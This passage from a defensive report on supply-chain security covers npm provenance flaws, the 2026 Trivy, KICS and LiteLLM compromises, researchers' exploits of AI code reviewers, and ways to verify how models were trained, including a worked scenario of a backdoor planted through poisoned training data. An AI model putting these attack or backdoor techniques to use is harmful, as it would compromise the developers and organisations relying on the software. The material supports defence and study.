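The last column shows why provenance is still worth using despite its failures. The security company Endor Labs found 1,136 malicious versions of 384 npm packages in a single campaign. The campaign spread mostly through stolen publishing tokens and without provenance. The March versions of LiteLLM also came from outside the project's pipeline.

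### When a repository's name changes hands

Provenance can also mislead when the repository it names has a new owner. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that npm's Trusted Publishing had identified some repositories only by name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted such a repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old name on GitHub. The stranger could then add a workflow with the expected filename and publish the maintainer's package without stealing any credentials.

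GitHub gives every repository a permanent number that does not change with its name. The identity tokens already included this number, but npm did not check it until the first successful publication from that repository. In the disclosure quoted by The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), Golan Myers of Bloom compares this to a lock that checks the address on the door but not who owns the house. The flaw therefore affected packages whose maintainers had set up Trusted Publishing for a repository but had never published from it.

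Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million monthly downloads in total, or several hundred each on average, so most were probably obscure. GitHub already retires some heavily used names when an account disappears, and Bloom says it counted only names that a stranger could claim. Its researchers carried out the whole attack on their own package and repositories.

A package published this way has valid provenance. The provenance lists the same repository name that the maintainer once registered, so a user who checks only the name will see nothing wrong. To detect the difference, a checker would have to compare the repository's permanent number with the original repository's number.

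Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until 2 October. A new Trusted Publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless somebody publishes with it, and the first publication ties it to the permanent number. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether the change applies to settings already used to publish, though Bloom's description suggests that npm was already checking the number for those. Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

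Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so many packages. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) adds that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. Attackers could have hijacked that package, but there is no evidence that they had.

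### How widely people use and check provenance

Provenance protects only users whose software checks it. Good current figures are hard to find on how many npm and PyPI packages carry attestations and how many installations verify them. The attacks of 2026 provide some indirect evidence. The campaign Endor Labs describes shows that npm still accepts releases without provenance, and OpenAI had to add software to validate the provenance of new packages.

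Some maintainers who set up Trusted Publishing may still publish with older methods. Bloom's 1,500 packages had Trusted Publishing settings that nobody had used. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one such setting per package, so a project with several release workflows sometimes had to keep a permanent token for the others. Anyone who stole that token could publish without going through the pipeline.

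Provenance offers a team some protection even while not all packages have it. If a package has had provenance from the same repository for a year and a new version has none, the team should treat that version as suspicious, because a release published with a stolen token would also lack provenance. This rule needs exceptions for projects that move to another build service. The team should also wait a few days before adopting new releases, because a hijacked pipeline can produce a malicious release with valid provenance.

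## What happens when the checking tool is compromised?

The tools a team uses to verify provenance and scan packages come through the same supply chain as everything else. An attacker can evade a scanner with a file its rules don't cover, as the damaged pickle files evaded Hugging Face's scanner. They can also exploit a flaw in a tool, such as a signature checker that skips a necessary comparison, or take control of the tool, usually by publishing a malicious version under its real name.

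A compromised verifier is the worst of the four attacks in this report. An attacker who fools a scanner leaves the team about as exposed as it would be without one, but an attacker who controls the scanner leaves the team worse off, even if every other file it uses is harmless. Scanners run automatically on every change, often on machines that hold credentials, and people believe their reports. In March 2026 attackers took over Trivy, a widely used scanner that searches container images and packages for known flaws.

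### The attacks on Trivy

Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had a workflow in its build pipeline that ran strangers' code with the project's own permissions, a weakness like the one at TanStack. According to Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), the workflow dated from October 2025, and a tool from Boost Security flagged it on 29 November. Three months later, someone using the GitHub account hackerbot-claw exploited the workflow and stole a token that at least 33 of Aqua's workflows used.

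Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, reports that the replacement took a few days. During that time, an attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new credentials as Aqua created them.

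Many projects run Trivy through an action, a ready-made step that their workflows fetch from GitHub by name and version tag. A tag is a label for one state of the code, and anyone with enough access can move it. On 19 March the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags of Trivy's main action to malicious code. The same Aqua page also gives this number as 75, a count taken from Socket, but by either count only tag 0.35.0 was unaffected. The same day, the attackers redirected all seven tags of a helper action that installs Trivy. They also released a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

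The malicious script stole the secrets it could find on the build machine and then ran the real scan, so users saw the normal report. Version 0.69.4 stole secrets and ran the scan at the same time. The attackers also copied the author, date and message of each original change, which made the project's history look normal. The forgeries lacked the original signatures, and changes dated 2021 built on code from March 2026, but few users would inspect the history of a tool whose report looked fine.

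According to Aqua's timeline, its team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC that day. But Aqua's list of exposure times shows the redirected tags remaining malicious until 05:40 the next morning, twelve hours after the attack began.

On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy's container image, which remained available for about ten hours, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua concludes that they had regained access after the first clean-up.

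Robert (2026), an independent critic of Aqua's response, points out that the full technical details came 13 days after the main attack. Aqua has not said how many credentials it missed, or which ones. It says its commercial products were safe because they adopt changes from the open-source version after a delay and a review. That is plausible, since a one-day delay would have avoided version 0.69.4, but Robert found no published outside audit confirming it.

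### Who lost what

The best-documented victim is the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cyber-security service of the EU institutions, reports that attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. They copied about 92 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The Commission's first alerts came five days later.

CERT-EU traces the theft to Trivy with "high confidence" for three reasons. The dates match, the attackers targeted Amazon credentials, and the Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy received through ordinary updates. The last reason is the strongest, because many attackers look for Amazon credentials.

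The total damage is much less certain. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) analyses records of 2,188 organisations whose files the attackers appear to have collected. 95% of them first appear in the records before 24 March, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases, so the attacks on scanners seem to have exposed far more organisations than the better-known attack on LiteLLM. SOCRadar stresses that these are possible exposures and that it rates only 56% of the matches as high confidence. In April, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reported that the security company Mandiant estimated more than 1,000 affected environments.

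### From Trivy to KICS and LiteLLM

On 23 March, attackers redirected 35 tags of the GitHub action for KICS, a scanner that checks the settings files for servers and networks. The malicious code was available for about four hours. KICS belongs to the security company Checkmarx, as Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* reports, though Aqua's page mistakenly calls it an Aqua scanner.

Checkmarx (2026) first called Trivy the "likely" source of the stolen credentials, and by June stated this as fact. Checkmarx also had trouble getting the attackers out. On 22 April they used credentials they still had to publish a malicious KICS container image, which stayed up for 28 minutes. On 9 May they published a malicious Checkmarx plugin for the build tool Jenkins. Checkmarx warned customers that scanning their code with its products would not show whether they had been attacked, because the malware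 had run on their build machines and left their code unchanged.

The evidence linking the Trivy compromise to LiteLLM is weaker than most accounts suggest. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) states as fact that LiteLLM's publishing token leaked through Trivy, but LiteLLM says only that it believes so. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined logs from LiteLLM's pipeline and found that every sampled run between 19 and 24 March had installed Trivy 0.69.3, which was clean. LiteLLM also did not use the redirected action.

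Boost Security concludes that the malicious version of Trivy did not arrive through this pipeline job and may have run elsewhere, perhaps on a developer's machine, but the logs don't rule the job out. The job installed Trivy as a Debian package, and GCVE lists Debian packages among the channels that distributed the malicious version for about three hours on 19 March. A run that Boost did not sample could have installed it then.

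There is better evidence that the same people carried out both attacks, though it doesn't show how they obtained the token. Of the 123 accounts that flooded LiteLLM's public discussion with meaningless comments, at least 89 had done the same to Trivy's a few days earlier.

| Link | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| February theft to March attack on Trivy | Aqua found credentials that still worked | Established, though SOCRadar says a different attacker carried out the first theft |
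| Trivy to the European Commission | The Commission ran a compromised version | High confidence |
| Trivy to Checkmarx and KICS | Checkmarx's investigation | Stated as fact by the victim |
| Trivy to LiteLLM | Same attackers, and LiteLLM ran Trivy unpinned | Probable, exact route unknown |

### Verifiers with flaws of their own

Attackers can sometimes exploit a flaw in a verifier instead of replacing it. Cosign is a widely used program that signs artifacts and checks their signatures using Sigstore and its public log. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes a flaw that let Cosign accept a signature accompanied by a log entry for something else. An attacker with a stolen key could therefore sign a malicious file without leaving a log entry that the key's owner would recognise.

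Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) rates the flaw medium, 5.5 out of 10, presumably because the attacker first needs a stolen key or identity. But the log is meant for cases where a key has been stolen. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw.

Trivy, too, had an earlier flaw that could expose users' cloud credentials when they scanned an image directly from a hostile registry. DepScope's *github.com/aquasecurity/trivy known bugs* records the advice for users of old versions to scan only images from trusted registries, but this excludes the images that most need scanning.

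AI code reviewers are attractive targets because they read changes proposed by strangers and often have permission to edit the repository. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security submitted a change for review and were able to run their own code on the reviewer's production servers. They gained read and write access to a million repositories, some private. In *How We Exploited Qodo*, Amiet (2026) reports a similar result for another reviewer, which also leaked an administrator's key to its maker's Amazon cloud account. Both were researchers' tests, but a criminal with the same access could have altered the code of many projects. In *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure*, CodeRabbit promises to keep sandboxes as the default security boundary for all its services.

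Tools that open models face the same problem. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that produces AIBOMs and loads models only in isolated containers, but notes that code which escapes from the container could still compromise the process. A service that converts pickle files to safetensors has to read the pickle first, so it also needs isolation. If that isolation fails, an attacker might be able to tamper with other people's models during conversion, and users would trust the results because they are in safetensors format.

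### When another scanner helps

Suppose a team runs three scanners and each misses 40% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss 6.4% of attacks (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all use the same list of known malware, they miss the same attacks, so together they still miss 40%.

Real scanners probably fall somewhere in between. For example, 30% of attacks might be a type that none of the scanners looks for, while each scanner independently misses one in seven of the others. Each still misses 40% overall, but together they miss 30.2%. Adding more scanners with the same blind spot could not bring this below 30%.

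Each scanner also gives attackers another target. If five tools have access to a team's credentials and each has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

The risks to different checking tools aren't independent. Trivy and KICS came from different companies, but the attackers compromised both within four days. This dependence makes it less likely that at least one tool is compromised in a given year, but more likely that several are compromised together.

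A scanner with access to credentials can do more harm than good. Suppose it catches 60% of malicious artifacts and has a 2% yearly chance of being compromised, and that a compromised scanner and an undetected malicious artifact would do equal harm. The scanner then prevents more harm than it causes only if the team's yearly chance of receiving a malicious artifact is above 3.3% (2% / 0.6). These numbers are illustrative, since there seem to be no good figures on how often attackers take over scanners. Taking away the scanner's credentials removes most of the harm a compromise could do and doesn't change its detection rate.

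### Keeping secrets from the scanner

A scanner usually needs access to little more than the files it checks. According to Boost Security, the LiteLLM job that ran Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, including publishing passwords, production database addresses and keys for many model providers. A malicious Trivy would have had almost nothing to steal if it had run in a separate job without these secrets.

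The evidence for this rule comes from such incidents, and there seems to be no study of how many breaches it prevents. The main drawback is the work of splitting the pipeline and passing files between its parts. For example, a separate program can download a private container image first, so that the scanner doesn't need the credential. Trivy's earlier flaw supports this arrangement, because it did not affect people who scanned images already on their machines.

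The scanner should also work on a copy of the files and return only a report, so that a malicious scanner can't alter a file after approving it. Blocking all its network connections except those it needs to update its list of known flaws makes theft even harder. Even with these measures, a malicious scanner could still falsely report that the files are clean.

### Pinning the tools

Pinning by hash protected many users in March. GCVE lists users as unaffected if they referred to Trivy's container image by its hash, and Checkmarx says the same of customers who used hashes from before the attacks. A waiting period would probably not have stopped the redirected tags, because they looked like versions that had been out for years.

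Pinning Trivy's main action to a commit from before 9 April 2025 did not fully protect users. They got the genuine action, but it fetched the helper by its tag, so the attackers' code still ran if the fetch happened during the four hours when the helper was malicious. Whatever a pinned tool downloads therefore has to be pinned too.

Users also have to check where a hash comes from. GitHub lets a workflow refer to code in a stranger's copy of a repository as if it were in the original. Snyk explains that the attackers used this to add their own code to Trivy's release process through a reference that looked like a properly pinned standard GitHub action.

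GitHub's "immutable" releases, whose tags nobody can move, are an easier alternative to hashes. GCVE credits this feature with protecting tag 0.35.0, but that tag already pointed to the code the attackers used as their starting point, so they may have had no reason to move it. GitHub also displayed the "Immutable" label beside the malicious tags, perhaps because the attackers had locked them after moving them.

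Pinning a tool also delays its security fixes. A team that pinned an old version of Cosign would have kept its flaw until somebody changed the pin.

### Verifiers that fail separately

If a team accepts a file only when two independent verifiers approve it, an attacker who controls one of them can't get a malicious file accepted. The attacker can still block harmless files, but the team will notice.

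It is hard to tell from the outside whether two scanners are independent. Scanners from different makers may use the same list of malware, and one maker may run the other's tool in its own pipeline. Robert recommends replacing Trivy with Grype and Syft. This may be sensible while doubts about Aqua remain, but a team that relies on Grype alone still has a single verifier. A better arrangement would combine different methods, such as reading code and running it in a sandbox, on machines with separate credentials.

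The evidence for using several verifiers is mixed. In the Hugging Face tests, a second scanner helped once, but two exploits got past every scanner. Using more scanners also produces more false alarms. If three scanners each flag 1% of harmless files independently, together they flag about 3%.

### A small, fixed checker

Scanners are large programs that need frequent updates to recognise new attacks. The program that makes the final decision can be much smaller. It can compare hashes, check signatures against a list of expected signers, and confirm that each required scan has a report for this exact file. Because these tasks rarely change, the team can review the program once, pin its version and isolate it from the scanners. Even a program with such a narrow task can have bugs, as Cosign's flaw shows.

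A checker should not be able to create the evidence it accepts. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a tool that verifies a model file before opening it, using a secret that may be shared with others. The paper acknowledges that anyone who holds the secret can produce evidence that passes the check. An attacker who took over such a checker could therefore approve files for every team that shared its secret. Public-key signatures avoid this because the checker needs only the public key, which can't create signatures.

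A small checker can't normally tell whether a scanner's report is true, but cryptography can help with some tasks. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes a prover that compiles a program and supplies a mathematical proof that the agreed compiler produced the finished file from the agreed source code. A verifier checks the proof without compiling anything, and the check fails if somebody has replaced the compiler or the file.

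The proof does not show that the agreed source code or compiler was harmless. Similarly, requiring proof that a scanner ran correctly would expose a tampered scanner, but not an attack that the genuine scanner misses. Such proofs also generally take far more computation than the original task, so they are unlikely to replace ordinary checks soon.

### Where the checking can stop

The small checker may itself need checking, as may the operating system and computer it runs on. *Modelstamp*'s tests cover attackers who replace a model, its record of hashes or both, or bring back an old pair that was once valid. But the tool doesn't claim to control the operating system, the Python interpreter or the process that runs the check. An attacker who controls any of these can presumably make the check report any result.

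Most teams can reasonably stop there. An attacker who controls the operating system of a production machine can usually take what they want without deceiving the verifier. Another check on that machine would be one more tool to maintain and one more target, and the attacker could disable it along with the others. Teams gain more from keeping logs on a separate machine and practising how to replace credentials quickly and completely, since Aqua and Checkmarx were both attacked again after incomplete clean-ups.

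A company that signs software for millions of users has reason to run the final check on two machines with different operating systems and administrators, and to release a file only if both agree. This roughly doubles the work of maintaining the checker, but an attacker has to compromise both machines. The company should obtain each machine's copy of the checker separately, or a single malicious download could compromise both.

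For ordinary software, independent rebuilders offer another way to avoid trusting any one builder or verifier. Cesarano and Monperrus define verifiability as the ability to detect tampering without having to trust the producer or the systems that stored and delivered the file. Model weights don't meet this standard because nobody can rebuild them exactly, so evidence about how a model was made has to come from the training process itself.

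## Can anyone verify how a model was trained?

Outsiders can check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, but this normally fails for a model because two runs of the same training produce different weights. A notable exception, since September 2026, is a small language model whose training outsiders can repeat step by step with identical results. For other models, researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence to use instead of comparing hashes.

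### Why two training runs differ

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

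A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that yields 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. Processors can also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences grow over thousands or millions of steps.

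This helps hide an attacker who has broken into a training cluster and trained a backdoor into the model (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger). The cluster's signed records are still valid. Anyone who repeats the training on clean machines will get a different hash, but this would also happen without an attack, so, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, the mismatch doesn't prove that the cluster was attacked.

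### Hashing the steps that do repeat

Cesarano and Monperrus think the most practical approach is to check each stage separately. Preparing the data, converting the file format and compressing the finished model can give identical results each time, so an auditor can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training needs another kind of evidence.

They have not built such a system, so its cost and the largest model it could handle have not been measured. The GGUF experiment showed that even the repeatable steps need careful records. The approach would expose an attacker who altered a model during conversion, but not one who altered it during training.

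### Making the training itself repeatable

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the sources of variation instead. Their company, Gensyn, wrote a library that performs every addition in a fixed order and makes different processors round the same way. The library computes each random number from the seed and the number's position. The order of the training data does not depend on how many GPUs are used.

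The resulting model has 1.61 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using 48 H100 GPUs for about a month. Although the GPUs originally shared the work, an auditor can replay a single step on one ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash. A match shows that this step used the declared code and data.

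Donaghy and colleagues put the training time at about five times that of optimised training. That figure excludes hashing the model's state, which Gensyn did at every step of the real run. With hashing included, they measured nearly seven times. To save time, they also used 8-bit arithmetic, which left the model somewhat worse at predicting text than a conventionally trained version.

Replaying all 80,957 steps would take roughly as much computing as the training did, so the plan is for many volunteers to check a few steps each. How many steps they check matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. If volunteers check a random 10% of the steps, a single altered step would be missed nine times out of ten. No one seems to have published how many steps outsiders have checked.

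Auditors also depend on Gensyn's library, which is proprietary. If someone tampered with it before training, the audit could repeat the tampered calculation and report a match.

### Repeating parts and allowing small differences

A short stretch of training drifts much less than a whole run. An auditor can therefore start from a checkpoint (a saved state of the model), repeat a few steps on ordinary hardware and accept a small difference in the result. The trainer has to publish hashes of the checkpoints before learning which stretches the auditor will choose. Otherwise, the trainer could prepare honest records for only those stretches.

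Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calculate how well such spot checks work. If a trainer has fabricated a share s of the stretches and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of catching the fraud is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

An auditor who makes five spot checks has a 97% chance of catching the fabrication if half the run is fabricated, but only about a 5% chance if 1% is. Raising that 5% to 95% takes about 300 checks. Spot checks are therefore a good way to catch a trainer who skipped much of the work, but they are likely to miss a backdoor that took only a few steps to insert.

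SciCheck also compares statistics from the whole run with those from the auditor's own run. One statistic measures how consistently the gradients, the corrections that training computes for each weight, point in one direction. If an attacker reverses a share r of the gradients, this measure falls to (1 − 2r)² of its normal value. Reversing a quarter of them lowers it to 25%, which is easy to detect, but reversing 1% lowers it only to 96%. Fabricated records that copied genuine statistics evaded every statistical detector the researchers tried, so most of SciCheck's accuracy came from the spot checks.

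The whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model once, mainly because of the auditor's own run. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than a small language model. The procedure rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a language model. It considers a company that pays a provider to fine-tune Qwen3-4B. The main tests trained only about 25 million of the model's four billion parameters. A committee replays randomly chosen intervals of the training and checks the gradients against a tolerance measured on ten types of GPU. In the intervals it checked, OVIG caught every simulated case of skipped data, outdated updates, reduced precision and altered inputs. An attacker who kept each change within the tolerance could no longer change any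 of the chosen answers.

The estimated overhead of 14.3% is low because the committee replays only 5% of the run. In the paper's example that means 25 of 500 intervals, so an attacker who tampers with one interval has a 95% chance that the committee won't check it. To compensate, Su and colleagues require the provider to put down a deposit, about $493 in the example, and the provider loses some or all of it if the committee finds a deviation. This may well deter a provider tempted to save on computing. It would not deter an intruder in the provider's cluster, because the provider would lose the deposit.

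### Secure hardware

Some recent processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read or change. The hardware also signs a hash of the software it loaded, so someone elsewhere can check what is running.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 GPU to attest training in this way. The system hashes the training examples as the program reads them, so later changes to the stored dataset do not affect the record. The signed result links the data, the operation and the finished model. The system adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations, but the model in the paper's training example was GPT-2, which is small by current standards.

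Speed does not seem to be the main obstacle for larger models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models with 41 billion and about 43 billion parameters on eight GPUs and found that the protected mode slowed training by 10% to 13%. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and did not measure how secure the protection is or how long attestation takes. They also used a single machine, whereas leading models train on thousands of GPUs across many machines.

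The guarantee depends on the hardware. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its links to other H100s, but the next generation encrypts both. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. For GPUs without a protected mode, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that a secure processor recompute some of the GPU's results without revealing which ones. These checks have to be rare because the secure processor is much slower than the GPU.

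Even perfect hardware attests only that a particular program ran. If the training software included a malicious package like the March versions of LiteLLM, the hardware would sign an accurate hash of the compromised software. An auditor would notice the compromise only by comparing that hash with one from a known clean copy.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of training shows mathematically that a model's weights came from running a stated procedure on a particular dataset. The auditor doesn't need special hardware or a second training run, and the trainer can keep the data and weights secret. In theory this is the strongest of these kinds of evidence, but it takes by far the most computation.

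The largest model among the earlier systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has 10.1 million parameters, and proving one training step takes 882 seconds. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B's training run had would take more than two years, for a model about 160 times smaller than OPEN-1B. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, takes tens of seconds at a similar model size. At 30 seconds a step, the same number of steps would still take four weeks.

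Proofs of training are more promising for fine-tuning because it can leave most of the model unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for training a small adapter on top of a large language model, including how the gradients are calculated.

The "proof of training" for large language models in the title of *zkLLMPoT* covers an evaluation of the finished model. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the trainer proves how well those weights predict them. This prevents the trainer from preparing a special model for the test, but it does not show how the weights were produced. The paper reports a time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, which Liang and colleagues calculated by adding up the times of separately measured operations instead of timing one complete proof.

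| Evidence | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the repeatable steps | Not measured | None |
| Exact replay (OPEN-1B) | Training 5 to 7 times slower, plus the audit | 1.61 billion parameters |
| Own run and spot checks (SciCheck) | 1.5 to 2.3 retrainings | 500,000 parameters |
| Replay of 5% with a tolerance (OVIG) | 14% more computing | 4 billion parameters, 25 million of them trained |
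| Secure hardware | 10% to 13% slower training | About 43 billion for speed, GPT-2 for attested training |
| Proof of every training step | 882 seconds per step | 10.1 million parameters |

Secure hardware is the closest to practical use for large models, provided the auditor trusts the chip makers. Exact replay requires less trust in hardware because auditors can use different machines, but few companies would accept training that costs five times as much.

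### A platform that trains and signs

In AIBoMGen, a prototype that researchers at Ghent University presented in January 2026, the model's developer hands the training over to a platform that both sides trust, and the platform writes the AIBOM itself. This approach relies on neither special hardware nor a second training run.

A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. A scheduler assigns the job to a worker, which trains the model in an isolated container while recording the software environment. The worker then hashes the inputs and outputs, puts the hashes into a signed in-toto statement, and creates and signs an AIBOM that refers to the statement. Anyone who receives the model can check the signature and compare the hashes. The platform can also rehash all its stored files to find any that have changed since.

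Developers cannot run their own code, because it could falsify the record. The prototype therefore offers only ready-made training in TensorFlow, for classification and regression on tables and images. Creating the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The file grows slightly with the dataset but stays small compared with the data and the model, so *AIBoMGen* calls the extra storage negligible. These tests ran on one computer with a consumer GPU, so they are weak evidence for how the prototype would perform on a cluster that trains language models.

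The threat evaluation is an argument about how the platform would respond to possible attacks, and the paper gives no success rates for attempted ones. Containers with few permissions make it harder to interfere with the training, though an escape from the container remains a risk. The evaluation doesn't cover undiscovered flaws in the platform.

The platform signs everything it produces with one key pair. Someone who stole the private key could issue a valid AIBOM for any model, including one the platform never trained. *AIBoMGen* suggests keeping the key in dedicated hardware, replacing it regularly and eventually giving each organisation its own key. The platform also uses Trivy to scan its worker containers, and attackers compromised Trivy two months after the paper appeared.

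### Checking the claims at a gate

Somebody still has to act on these records. In March 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed a gate that separates claims about training from claims about release. The training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs. The release claims include the file format, any bundled code, scan results, and the network and file access the model needs.

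If a model's maker claims that it uses a safe file format, the gate inspects the format. If the maker declares which permissions the model needs, the deployment system can refuse all others. A claim about training data is harder to test. The gate can verify who signed it, but users have to trust the signer about the content unless it comes from a source such as secure hardware or a trusted training platform.

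Tan and colleagues illustrate the gate with a hypothetical model from a public hub that has no signer and uses a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the company has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and the gate would block the model if it made a suspicious network connection.

They have not tested any of this yet. They plan to recreate the PyTorch dependency confusion attack and to run the gate on the malicious models that MalHug found and on models with backdoors. One planned measure is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that flagged everything would score perfectly on this measure, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless files will matter just as much.

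### Faithful training on poisoned data

All these methods compare the training with a description of it, so they cannot detect an attack that is already part of the description. Suppose someone publishes thousands of invented insurance cases in which every claim containing a certain phrase gets paid, and the cases end up in a public dataset. A developer downloads the dataset, records its hash and trains a model on it as stated. The hashes match, the secure hardware attests that the stated dataset was used, and an exact replay reproduces the same model with its backdoor.

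*AIBoMGen* acknowledges that valid but malicious data will evade its checks. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit can detect backdoors that come from undisclosed data. That is true, but it doesn't cover backdoors that come from disclosed data. OPEN-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, which would take a person more than ten years to read at one per second without a break.

A reliable record does help after someone discovers harmful training data. In December 2023, Stanford researchers identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list all the image generators derived from the dataset. If each had come with an AIBOM that included the dataset's hash, a search could have found them.

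### Looking for backdoors in the finished weights

If the data were already poisoned, the remaining defence is to examine the model itself, and ordinary benchmarks are little help with this. Su and colleagues manipulated the training of an image model and of Qwen3-4B to change ten chosen predictions in each. All the changes succeeded, while overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points. The targets were probably easy to change, because the paper's main attack test used examples on which the model was almost undecided. The attack also changed only single answers, and a backdoor with a secret trigger could be even harder to notice.

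A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger cannot try every possibility, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences. Researchers have therefore developed methods that search a model for signs of a backdoor. Tan and colleagues cite one of them, CLIBE (2025), for models that process text. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, since an attacker can design one that the known methods miss.

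The insurance team can instead limit the damage a backdoor could do. If its assistant only recommends payments, and a person or a separate program checks each claim against the policy, a hidden phrase cannot release money by itself.
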